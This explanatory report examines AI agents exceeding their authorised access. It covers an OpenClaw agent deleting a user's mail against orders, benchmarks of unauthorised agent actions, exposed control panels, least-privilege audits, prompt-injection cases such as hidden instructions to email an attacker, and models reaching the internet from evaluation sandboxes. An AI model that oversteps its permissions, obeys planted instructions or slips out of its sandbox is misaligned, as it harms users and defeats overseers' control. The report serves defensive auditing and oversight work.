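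Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages. The agent may not have read them yet. Pirch and colleagues describe a general design for agents of this type in which the software takes up one message, alternates between the model and its tools until the job is finished, and only then waits for the next. If Yue's agent worked this way, it would not have read her orders to stop until it had finished the job.

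When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, it replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). But her question repeated the instruction, so the answer is poor evidence that the agent still had the instruction while it was deleting.

The agent needed only read access to suggest deletions. Yue had authorised it to read her mail and to delete messages once she approved, but it could delete them at any time. A reviewer could easily have overlooked this excess access, because the agent would have needed delete access as soon as she accepted its suggestions.

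### Limits in a prompt and limits in software

Yue's instruction was a limit written in a prompt, so it could work only while it stayed in the model's context and the model interpreted it correctly and followed it. An enforced limit is a check in ordinary software outside the model. If Yue had given the agent a read-only mail login, the mail service would have blocked the deletions whether or not the instruction was still in the model's context.

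Limits set in the prompt have some effect, since a direct order usually stopped Mythos 5 in AISI's replays. But in Anthropic's replays, a reminder about scope worked much less often once the model had taken a few more turns. So an instruction given at the start of a job covering thousands of emails may be weak even if it remains in the context after compaction.

Saving the instruction in a file protects it from compaction but does not enforce it. After the deletions, Yue's agent added a rule to its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting, according to the website VelvetShark. Pirch and colleagues examined the files that shape such agents and concluded that any security guidance in them can "be bypassed by later context".

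OpenClaw also publishes a hardened configuration with enforced limits. It blocks shell commands and file access, and the user can switch tools back on selectively. This configuration would have stopped Yue's agent from deleting mail with commands, but the agent also used commands to search the mail, so it could not have done the job. A read-only login would have suited the task better.

The login also has the advantage of being outside the agent's reach. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that all four controlled access to files at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, warns that malicious material can switch off security features within the agent. A setting on the user's machine is therefore a weaker limit than a refusal by the mail service, unless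 something stops the agent from changing it.

### How often agents exceed their users' authority

In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how often agents cross limits that exist only in words, in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instructions, then adapted and varied them to make 286 test tasks. For each task, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing it, and the specific actions the user had not authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent oversteps if it posts there from the user's account.

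The agents worked in a sandbox with imitation services. The researchers deliberately left the unauthorised action possible, but made sure the agent could finish the task without it. A simulated user answered any questions the agent asked. Every task also pressured the agent to overstep, for example through a vague instruction, an approved route that took more steps than a shortcut, or commands planted by an attacker. Some tasks involved so much material that the agent could lose an early detail about its limits, which Yue believes happened to her agent.

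Zhang and colleagues tested Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran each model at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at the same effort in the same harness.

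More reasoning barely changed the average rate of overstepping, from 19.3% at low effort to 19.1% at high effort. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%). Asking the user seemed to help. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the others. The researchers did not assign whether agents asked, so some of that difference may come from the kinds of task or run in which agents tend to ask.

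The study measures agents' use of access that is available but unauthorised. Each agent was deliberately given more access than it was authorised to use, and only the instruction and the model's judgement kept it within bounds. Agents couldn't have taken the listed actions if the sandbox had blocked them, so the result supports enforcing limits where possible. It doesn't show how often agents would try to break through an enforced limit, or how many agents in ordinary use have more access than they need.

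Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go beyond what the user authorised on one of them. Every task came from a case in which an agent had overstepped, and every one included some pressure to do it again, so the rate for everyday errands could be much lower. However, the researchers counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so they would have missed other kinds of overstepping. A language model judged the runs and agreed with a human on 97 of 100.

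The researchers did not test OpenClaw, and their results suggest that the software around a model affects how often the model oversteps. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness but 18.9% in Anthropic's. The researchers also stopped each run after about five minutes or 35 turns, whereas an OpenClaw assistant may run for weeks and build up a long history.

### Control panels that strangers could reach

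Yue was the only person giving her agent orders, but other users had let strangers reach their agents, often without knowing it. OpenClaw runs a program called the gateway, which receives messages for the agent and serves a control panel that the user opens in a web browser. If the gateway accepts connections from the internet, anyone who finds its address can load the panel, or at least its login page.

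Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, found hundreds of exposed panels in a quick search. MITRE dates what appears to be the same discovery to 25 January. An outsider could use a misconfigured panel to read the agent's configuration file, which held the credentials for every connected service. They could also type requests into the chat window, and the agent would carry them out. O'Reilly said an outsider could download months of private messages, write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name, and change what the owner saw.

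Two companies then scanned the whole internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted web pages with the control panel's title. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* also started with titles, then searched for the favicon, the small icon a browser shows beside a page's name.

| Scan | Date in 2026 | What counted as an instance | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | a page titled "Moltbot Control" or "Clawdbot Control" | 21,639 |
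| SecurityScorecard, first search | early February | a page with a control panel title | 24,034 |
| SecurityScorecard, second search | published 9 February | a page with one of the project's icons | 40,214 |

Much of the growth that SecurityScorecard reported during a day of research, from 24,034 instances to 40,214, probably came from the change of method, because only 23,505 of the larger group showed an active control panel, close to the first figure. The 40,214 instances were at 28,663 separate internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Exposure did grow quickly before that. Censys saw the number of instances rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, even though it did not search for the newest title, "OpenClaw Control".

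These counts cover every panel that strangers could reach, whether or not they could use it. Censys found that most of the instances it saw still required a token, the password that OpenClaw generates. SecurityScorecard described the panels as having "full system access", which is misleading for any panel with a working login. Its evidence about old software is more worrying, because 78% of the panels with a readable title still used one of the two earlier names and so had probably not received the security fixes released on 29 January.

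### The settings behind the exposure

The two companies disagreed about whether OpenClaw or its users had exposed the panels. SecurityScorecard said the gateway accepted connections from every network "out of the box", while Censys said that by default it accepted them only from the machine it ran on. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a review of the source code, found that the default depended on how the program was installed. An ordinary installation accepted only local connections, but one using Docker Compose, a common tool for running software in containers, accepted connections from the network because traffic has to reach the container from outside it.

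The review examined a February version and acknowledged that older versions, which most of the exposed machines were running, may have been more permissive. OpenClaw's *Security* page still lists containers as a deliberate exception that "default to an exposed bind". The surrounding network determines whether such a container can be reached from the internet, so a user who followed the standard steps on a rented server could expose the control panel without meaning to. Other users changed the setting themselves, perhaps to reach their assistant from a phone. Neither scan shows how many users were in each group.

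A second default affected people who had kept the gateway local. In the February version, connections from the same machine did not need a password, on the assumption that anyone using the machine was its owner. But some users also ran a reverse proxy on that machine, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them on. Unless the gateway recognised the proxy, a stranger's request could look local and get in without a password. Tenable's *From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw* lists such authentication bypasses and exposed panels among the agent's severe threats.

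OpenClaw has since closed much of this gap. On 26 January, its developers tightened a check that stops the gateway from starting on an open network without a password or token. This is a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, because a user who forgets to set a password gets an error message instead of an open panel. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure* page, setup now creates a token even for local use, and the gateway no longer treats a request as local if it appears to have come through an unrecognised proxy. The gateway also rejects blank passwords and the sample passwords in its guides.

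These changes protect only people who install them. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* notes that exposure usually falls after a first scan, as owners apply fixes, but that OpenClaw's kept rising as new users arrived.

Correct settings did not always protect users either. A flaw fixed on 29 January let an attacker steal the owner's token by getting the owner to click a link, even if the gateway accepted only local connections. The attacker could then turn off the agent's confirmation prompts and break out of its sandbox, according to MITRE. Another flaw, recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-28395* (2026), could open a service used by OpenClaw's browser extension to outside networks under certain settings. By the time Pirch and colleagues wrote their paper, the project had more than 100 published vulnerabilities.

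### Outsiders borrow what the user granted

An exposed panel lets outsiders use the agent without expanding the agent's own access. SecurityScorecard writes that "the attacker inherits whatever access the agent already has." Unlike in a confused deputy attack, the outsider doesn't need to trick the agent, because the agent treats anyone at the panel as its owner. OpenClaw's token makes this worse because it gives whoever holds it full control of the gateway, and the user cannot issue a narrower version.

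The harm from an exposed panel therefore depends on how much access the owner gave the agent. A stranger who took over an agent with a read-only mail login could still read private messages, but could not delete them or email the owner's contacts. The same restriction would have protected Yue from her own agent, while closing the panel would not have helped her because no outsider was involved.

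## Auditing what was granted: an access review in a financial firm

OpenClaw's users decide how much access to give their agents, and nobody asks them to explain, whereas regulated companies must justify the access they grant. In an access review, auditors go through the permissions that each person or program holds and ask someone to explain why they are needed. Companies were doing this for employees long before they had agents. Access reviews are the closest thing in ordinary business to a deployment audit, although companies usually conduct them after granting access and repeat them at intervals.

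Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* what happened when agents came under such reviews in US consumer finance. They had helped deploy agents for a credit product's "Know Your Customer" checks, which confirm applicants' identities. One agent coordinated four others, whose jobs included verifying documents and fetching credit bureau records. The older process handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days for each. The agents settled about four in five cases the same day and sent the rest to human reviewers.

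### Permissions without a reason

The agents needed credentials for their tools. The company's access system was designed for employees, who have roles and lists of duties, and couldn't tie a credential to one agent's task. Staff therefore gave the agents production service accounts (logins for programs), which had far more permissions than any single identity check required.

Access reviews then revealed permissions that no role justified. Nobody had abused any of the tools, but Guda and colleagues still regard the excess as a control failure, because a regulated company must be able to show an auditor that the agent "could not have exceeded its mandate". Logs of good behaviour cannot show this, since they record only what the agent did.

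This grant was intentional but careless. Staff knowingly issued the accounts and the access system worked as designed, but probably nobody had decided that an identity-check agent should have each of those permissions. PocketOS similarly got its overpowered token by choosing the easiest one to create.

Guda and colleagues do not report how many permissions were unjustified or what those permissions allowed, and the company's audit records are confidential. Their account explains how this kind of excess arises, but not how large or common it is.

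### What Article 26 requires

Guda and colleagues argue that regulation turns least privilege from good practice into something a company must be able to prove. US bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 but explicitly left out agentic AI, so the argument relies partly on the EU's AI Act. Article 26(1) requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure they follow the systems' instructions for use. Article 26(2) requires them to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Guda and colleagues conclude that if an agent has tools beyond those its instructions cover, its deployer is in breach before any attack occurs.

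The text supports a weaker claim. Neither paragraph mentions permissions or least privilege, and the first covers how a deployer uses a system, whereas a spare permission is one the agent has not used. A regulator could reasonably decide that appropriate measures include removing tools that the instructions rule out. But if the instructions list no tools, an auditor has nothing in the article to compare the agent's access with.

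The system's provider writes the instructions. According to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. A lender that built its own agent would therefore write the instructions it had to follow, and could write them broadly.

The act may not cover identity checks. Its high-risk list includes systems that evaluate creditworthiness, with an exception for those that detect fraud, and confirming someone's identity does not clearly count as either purpose. The agents Guda and colleagues describe also worked on a US product, so the paper's reading of the act is mainly relevant to similar systems in Europe.

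Article 26 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to the listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay did not change the main duty, since the first paragraph is the same in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also keep logs for at least six months. This would help with access reviews because a reviewer needs a record of what the agent did.

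### The review step by step

Suppose a lender has an identity-check agent that works through a single service account. The reviewer first lists every action the agent's tools and credentials permit and finds 40, such as reading a credit report or editing a customer's address. This list should come from the systems that enforce the permissions, because people can be wrong about what a credential allows, as Crane was about his Railway token.

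The list also has to include whatever the tools can trigger. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, gives the example of a sandboxed agent that can start an automated software pipeline. If the pipeline runs with production credentials, the agent can cause changes its own account would not allow.

Next, the person responsible for identity checks writes down the agent's task, precisely enough to show which permissions it doesn't need. For example, the task might be "Confirm the applicant's identity from documents and credit-bureau records, then pass, reject or refer the case." "Help with customer onboarding" is too vague because it would justify almost any permission. It is best to write the description before looking at the list of permissions, because it is tempting to fit the description to the access the agent already has.

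The reviewer then compares the 40 permitted actions with the task and finds that the task requires 12 of them. The reviewer also compares the permitted actions with the past 90 days of logs and finds that the agent used 14.

| | Used in the past 90 days | Not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the task | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Not needed for the task | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Total | 14 | 26 | 40 |

The comparison with the logs is useful only if the logs link each action to a case. In the deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, the tools kept logs, but auditors could not at first match the entries to individual applicants. The team solved this by including a case number in every tool call, which meant changing and retesting every existing tool. Without that link, a reviewer could see that the account had edited an address but not whether an identity check had required the edit.

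The reviewer asks for an owner and a reason for each of the 28 actions that the task does not need. Nobody claims 18 of the 24 unused ones, so the reviewer removes those 18. The other six belong to a monthly reporting program that shares the service account, so that program gets its own account.

The agent did use four of the unneeded actions. Three of them correct an applicant's name, address and date of birth. The head of customer records wants to keep these because they save applicants from starting again, and agrees that a person will approve each change. The fourth lets the agent read the applicant's full credit report, when the identity details would be enough. Nobody can justify this access, so the reviewer removes it. The agent is left with 15 actions, three of which require approval.

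Recording an owner gives the next reviewer someone to ask whether the reason still holds. The lender should also repeat the review whenever it changes the agent's model, since AISI's approval of open internet access had stayed in place after newer models replaced the ones it was made for.

### Why use is a poor guide to need

A quicker review would remove every action the agent had not used, without checking what its task requires. In this example, that would leave 14 actions, almost the same number as the full review, but not the right set. The agent would keep access to the full credit report and could still correct customers' records without approval, and it would lose two actions that it needs.

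One of those two is for reporting a match with a sanctions list, and no applicant matched during the 90 days. The other fetches only the identity details from the credit bureau, and the agent never used it because it always fetched the full report.

A real agent made this kind of choice in Goel's experiment. It ran on GPT-5.1, and its one task required only reading and writing files, but it also had a tool for running any command on the machine. It used that tool in 4 of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the logs of those four would have made the broader tool look necessary.

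Ordinary safety training does not reliably prevent models from using high-privilege tools unnecessarily. Yang and colleagues gave models a choice between low-privilege and high-privilege tools, and included some models with extra training to refuse harmful requests. That training cut Ministral-8B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of unnecessary high-privilege tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B also became much less harmful, but its rate of unnecessary high-privilege use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Recognising a bad request is evidently a different skill from choosing the narrower tool for a good one. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better and brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27%.

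Labelling the tools takes less effort than retraining the model. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. They added a note to each tool's description that gave its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. A tool that edits one record through the normal process might be rated 3, while one that writes directly to the database might be rated 8. As a control, they tried notes in the same format about response times.

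Of the two kinds of notes, only the privilege notes helped. With them, Qwen3.5-397B used a high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones in 19.1% of scenarios, down from 38.4%. But the model often tried each low-privilege tool once, hit the temporary fault the researchers had built in, and then turned to a high-privilege tool, even though retrying any of the low-privilege tools would have worked. The share of scenarios it completed without a high-privilege tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. When the researchers also told it to prefer minimal permissions and to retry at the same privilege level, that share reached 51.1%.

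Even then, the model used a high-privilege tool in 39.3% of scenarios. If a narrower tool will do the job, removing the broader one is more dependable than relying on the agent to choose well, but work may stop when the narrower tool fails. This can be seen in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually tried each low-privilege tool once and then reported the failure. It rarely used more privilege than it needed, but without notes or instructions it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios.

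### Three causes and three remedies

Removing permissions is one of several ways to deal with what a review finds. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces excessive agency to three causes, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | OWASP's example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | A tool for reading documents can also modify and delete them | Use a tool that only reads |
| Excessive permissions | A tool for reading data connects to the database with an account that can also change and delete records | Give the account read access only |
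| Excessive autonomy | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking | Require the user's approval |

A single problem can have all three causes. OWASP describes an assistant that summarises a user's email. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this with a tool that cannot send mail, a read-only login to the mail service, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message.

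These three remedies differ in strength. A read-only login works even if the agent reaches the mail service without the tool, and it would also have protected Yue's inbox. Approval depends on the user reading each message properly, but it is the only remedy that would suit an assistant whose job includes sending mail.

One of OWASP's examples of excessive functionality is a tool that developers tried and then replaced, but never disconnected. Because the tool was once approved, a reviewer who checks it against old approvals might not notice a problem, but one who asks who needs it now would find that nobody does.

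Excessive agency rose from sixth in OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models to third in the 2026 edition, published in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says that experts' rankings and the record of real incidents agree more clearly on this risk than on any other.

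OWASP's list combines expert opinion with data from thousands of incidents, and the two can differ widely. Prompt injection ranks first, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer reach public databases. Excessive agency's third place therefore reflects how seriously specialists take it, and is weak evidence of how many companies have agents with too much access.

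### Automating the comparison

A manual review sets a single list of permissions that covers every case the agent handles, though each case may need only a few of them. Software can compare the agent's permissions with its actions far more often than a person can, but it still needs a reliable account of what the agent should be doing.

Guda and colleagues' design checks every tool call against a list of actions allowed for the agent's role and workflow. The software blocks any other call and records the attempt. They prove that, under certain conditions, a program can determine from the case number alone whether the agent followed this rule and four others, including rules on using current policy and removing personal data.

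The guarantee holds only if every tool call goes through the check, because the records will not show a call that bypasses it. Guda and colleagues consider such bypasses the main way the guarantee fails in practice. The list of allowed actions must also be correct. If it gives the agent too much access, the software will approve the excess every time, so somebody still has to carry out the access review. Even with a correct list, the check would not detect an agent misusing an allowed action, such as rejecting an applicant without good reason.

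Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, tries to automate the harder step of working out what a task needs. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools. It then writes a plan, called an intent graph, that lists the tools the task should require, the values they may receive and, where it matters, the order in which the agent should use them. Ordinary software compares each of the agent's actions with the plan. Because the model writes the plan before the agent reads any emails or web pages, instructions hidden in them cannot change the plan.

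For example, a user asked who else was coming to a networking event and wanted their email addresses and a summary. The plan included only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contained hidden instructions to email an attacker, and in the recorded run the agent obeyed them. With the audit in place, the software would have blocked the email because sending mail was not in the plan.

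Shavit tested the audit on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. The agent in those runs used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The table shows results for 76 tasks that Shavit had not used while designing the audit.

| What the software checked | Attacks that would have succeeded | Tasks without an attack that it would have interrupted |
|---|---|---|
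| Nothing | 45.7% | none |
| Tools | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and values | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Tools, values and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The full audit cut the attacks' success rate by about 93%, but it would also have interrupted two in five legitimate tasks. The list of tools provided most of the protection with the fewest interruptions. Some interruptions are hard to avoid, because at least 15% of the tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. The lender's reviewer had the same difficulty with the sanctions report, because it is hard to list everything a task might require before it begins.

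Shavit reduced the interruptions by exempting tools that only read the user's own data, reasoning that an attacker gains nothing until the agent sends or changes something. With this exemption and no check on order, the software would have blocked 8.8% of legitimate tasks outright, and 4.3% of attacks would have reached a harmful step. The exemption suits a personal assistant better than a lender's agent. An identity-check agent that reads unrelated customers' records has already exceeded its task, even if it never sends them.

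Shavit also ran a small live pilot with GPT-5.2, in which the hidden instructions reached the agent in all 20 runs and it followed them in none. Because there were no successful attacks for the audit to prevent, its benefit for newer models is unknown, and the 93% figure should not be read as a forecast for them. The pilot also does not show that GPT-5.2 is immune, since it used only one type of attack and 20 runs. If the runs were independent, a model that followed the instructions about 14% of the time would still have a 5% chance of following them in none of the 20.

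Replaying old runs also assumes that a blocked agent gives up, which can bias the results in either direction. A blocked agent might look for another way in, as the agents in OpenAI's July incident did, or it might find a legitimate way to finish the user's task. In AgentDojo's simpler defence, a model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts. In live runs with the same GPT-4o agent, this cut successful attacks to 6.5% without reducing the number of tasks completed. Shavit does not claim that the more elaborate audit is better overall.

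The plan also depends on the request coming from the right person. When Shavit simulated someone else taking over a user's session, the audit detected the takeover no better than chance, because the intruder's requests produced plans that allowed what the intruder wanted.

### Permissions that are risky only together

Even a careful reviewer can approve a dangerous combination of permissions by considering them one at a time. Suppose the lender's identity-check agent can write notes on an applicant's case, and a second agent in the payments department reads those notes and can release a loan. Each permission has an owner and a good reason. But an applicant who hides an instruction in an uploaded document might get the first agent to copy it into the notes, where the second agent would read it.

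*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that companies should therefore consider both what an agent can do itself and what it could bring about through other agents. For example, an agent that cannot read sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. The paper proposes a way to find such combinations from a company's list of permissions.

The method represents the company as a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, departments at depth 1 and teams at depth 2. The distance between two different resources depends on the depth *D* of the smallest unit that contains both:

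distance = 1 / 2^(2*D* + 1)

The distance is 1/2 for resources in different departments, 1/8 for those in different teams of one department, and 1/32 for those in the same team. The method then multiplies this distance by a number from 1 to 2, depending on how sensitive the resources are. Each level of the tree changes the distance by a factor of four, so sensitivity can change the ranking only within a level.

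One agent can influence another if it can write something that the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. When they share a resource, their connection's score is the largest distance, adjusted for sensitivity, between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. At the lender, the first agent writes case notes in the onboarding department, and the second reads those notes and the payments ledger. The notes and the ledger are in different departments, so the distance between them is 0.5. If the ledger's sensitivity gives a multiplier of 1.75, the score is 0.875.

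The company chooses a threshold and keeps every connection that reaches it. With a threshold of 0.5, this connection would stay, and the reviewer would list releasing loans as a possible effect of the identity-check agent. The reviewer would then follow any further connections from the payments agent. If the result looks dangerous, the company could redesign the permissions or require a person to approve the loan before it is released.

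Parisel illustrates the method on a made-up company, so nobody yet knows how many false alarms it would raise in a real one. A connection means only that one agent could influence another. Setting the threshold is a matter of judgement, and a low one could connect nearly every agent in the company. The method also relies on a complete list of permissions. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a package service that nobody had intended for that use, and a reviewer working from the intended permissions would have missed the connection.

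Goel's experiment offers some evidence that combinations also matter within a single agent. The agent could read files and run automated scripts. In one scenario, a script combined ordinary steps in a way that sent secrets out of the system, and this happened in all 10 runs when there was no check on the scripts. Because the experiment was designed to expose the risk, it shows that the combination can cause harm, but not how often it would in normal work.

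Removing unneeded permissions first makes combinations much easier to review. The lender's agent began with 40 permitted actions, which form 780 pairs. The 15 actions that remained form 105 pairs, few enough for a person to check by hand. Checking chains that run through other agents would still require software.

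## Auditing what was exposed: the test-environment checks of August 2026

An access review starts from a list of permissions, so it cannot find a connection that nobody knows about. An auditor has to examine the environment itself to find one. On 31 August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had reached the internet from Irregular's exercises, Anthropic published a set of checks for doing this. It follows these checks in its own tests and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them.

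Anthropic had concluded that it was "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of each test environment. If one setting was wrong, there was little else to contain a model. The new practices add layers. By default, partners should run every cyber evaluation in a sandbox with no internet access, keep the keys to the model outside it, and verify this configuration before each evaluation. They should have the model try to break out under supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable in principle. The prompt should state the limits of the exercise as instructions, and a monitor should watch each run live and end it if the model crosses them.

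Anthropic says it singles out hacking tests because they favour models that persist and find ways around obstacles, and because evaluators run the tests many thousands of times, so even a rare failure is likely to happen eventually.

### Testing whether a connection succeeds

The simplest check is a connection test, in which someone tries to reach a harmless outside address from inside the sandbox. Under Anthropic's default, every attempt should fail except one to the model's own API, the service that passes input to the model and returns its replies. The test doesn't depend on how any model behaves, so it would have revealed the direct connection in Opus 4.7's exercise before the first run.

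A failed connection attempt is reassuring only if the test works, because a mistyped address makes the attempt fail just as a closed network does. The tester should run the same test on a machine known to be online, where it should succeed.

A connection test also covers only the machine it runs on, and in three of the four Claude exercises the way out was beyond the agent's starting machine. To find such routes, the tester has to repeat the check with the access the agent would have after each successful step, which takes much longer and requires knowing how the exercise works.

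Keeping the model's API keys outside the sandbox limits what an agent can do with the one connection it is allowed. With a key, an agent might be able to run unmonitored copies of the model. A relay outside the sandbox can add the key to each request, so the agent never has it. This prevents one kind of exposure but doesn't detect any, so somebody still has to scan the sandbox for stored secrets to confirm that no key is inside.

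Connection tests also cannot show what an agent could learn from its surroundings. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes how staff ran OpenClaw in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that wanted to deceive the staff could have used these details, even from a sandbox with no open connection.

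### Testing whether a barrier holds

A connection test would not have found the flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited, because the route was closed until the agents opened it. Finding such a flaw requires an adversarial test, in which someone tries to break the barrier.

Anthropic asks partners to have the model they are about to evaluate check the sandbox. The model first reads the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely. The sandbox has no internet access during the trial and ideally sits inside a second sandbox, so that an escape leads only to another closed environment.

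Using the same model tests the sandbox against an agent as skilled as the one it will have to contain. Ordering the model to escape shows whether it can, even if it wouldn't otherwise try. A model that normally respects boundaries might complete hundreds of evaluations without revealing that its sandbox is weak, and the next model might be less restrained.

The trial itself carries some risk. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, says testers should use AI systems in the trial only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. It recommends human testers as well.

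A sandbox that survives trial runs has withstood one model for a limited time. Suppose it has a flaw that the model finds in one of every 1,000 runs on average, and that the runs are independent. Ten trial runs would have about a 1% chance of revealing the flaw, but an evaluation of 1,000 runs would have a 63% chance of at least one escape. The partner would need about 3,000 trial runs for a 95% chance of finding the flaw before the evaluation. This is why Anthropic recommends testing at length before an evaluation that will involve hundreds or thousands of runs. Trials with one agent at a time would still miss anything that only a group of agents like OpenAI's could do together.

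Disconnecting the internet also makes the trial less realistic if the evaluation will not be fully offline. A partner that relies on a package service like OpenAI's would have to connect that service to a simulated internet during the trial or leave the most exposed part of its setup untested.

Configuration checks are necessary even when barriers are strong. Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

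### Solvable tasks and written limits

Two of the August practices make an agent less likely to look for unintended access. The first is to confirm that the task has a solution. AISI's faulty prompts had ruled out the intended route in some runs, and it is also adding checks that agents can solve each task in the way its designers intended.

A check before the run would have caught AISI's faulty prompts, but not the problem in two of the Claude incidents, where the target worked at first and failed later. An evaluator can catch such failures by checking the target throughout the run and stopping the run when the target no longer responds.

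Confirming that a task is solvable can also conflict with the purpose of the evaluation. The surest confirmation is a known solution, but ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some are probably impossible, and others may just be harder than any task models have solved so far. Removing all 198 would make the evaluation safer but would also remove the tasks most useful for measuring a stronger model.

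The second practice is to list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network in the prompt. Anthropic wants these written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the claim is false, and a model that relies on it may mistake real websites for simulated ones. The instruction still applies when the connection is open, and it gives a monitor a definite rule to apply.

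An instruction doesn't reveal an open connection, and a model may stop following the instruction. In Anthropic's replays with Mythos 5, a reminder about scope worked 90% of the time, but only 55% of the time after one intervening turn. A prompt written at the start of a run lasting 10 hours or more may therefore have little influence by the end.

### Searching past transcripts

A transcript records a model's reasoning, its actions and the results. Searching transcripts can show whether a model used exposed access, and it may be the only way to check once the environment no longer exists or has changed. Anthropic found all four Claude incidents by searching transcripts.

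Anthropic began its review on 23 July with 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, the next day. To work quickly, it had relied on AI agents to search the records, and they missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR's investigation. The missed transcripts included the fourth incident, from January.

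Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage escalated 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Spending five minutes on each escalated transcript would take a person more than 750,000 hours, so a search on this scale has to rely on a model. Finding all four known incidents is a good sign but weak evidence that the search would find unknown ones. A search that found only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew beforehand what these four looked like.

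A connection test shows whether a route is open, an adversarial test shows whether a barrier holds against a particular attacker, and a transcript search shows whether a model has used a route.

| Problem | Connection test | Adversarial test | Transcript search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open connection that no model has used | finds it | probably finds it | misses it |
| Connection open only from a machine the agent must capture | finds it if the tester checks that machine | finds it if the model gets that far | finds it only if a model used it |
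| Unknown flaw in a service | misses it | may find it | finds it only if a model exploited it |
| Exposure in an environment that no longer exists | too late | too late | finds it if a model used it and the records survive |

### How much a sample would have found

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the runs finished. The figures from its first search show that a sample can be expected to find little when few runs are affected.

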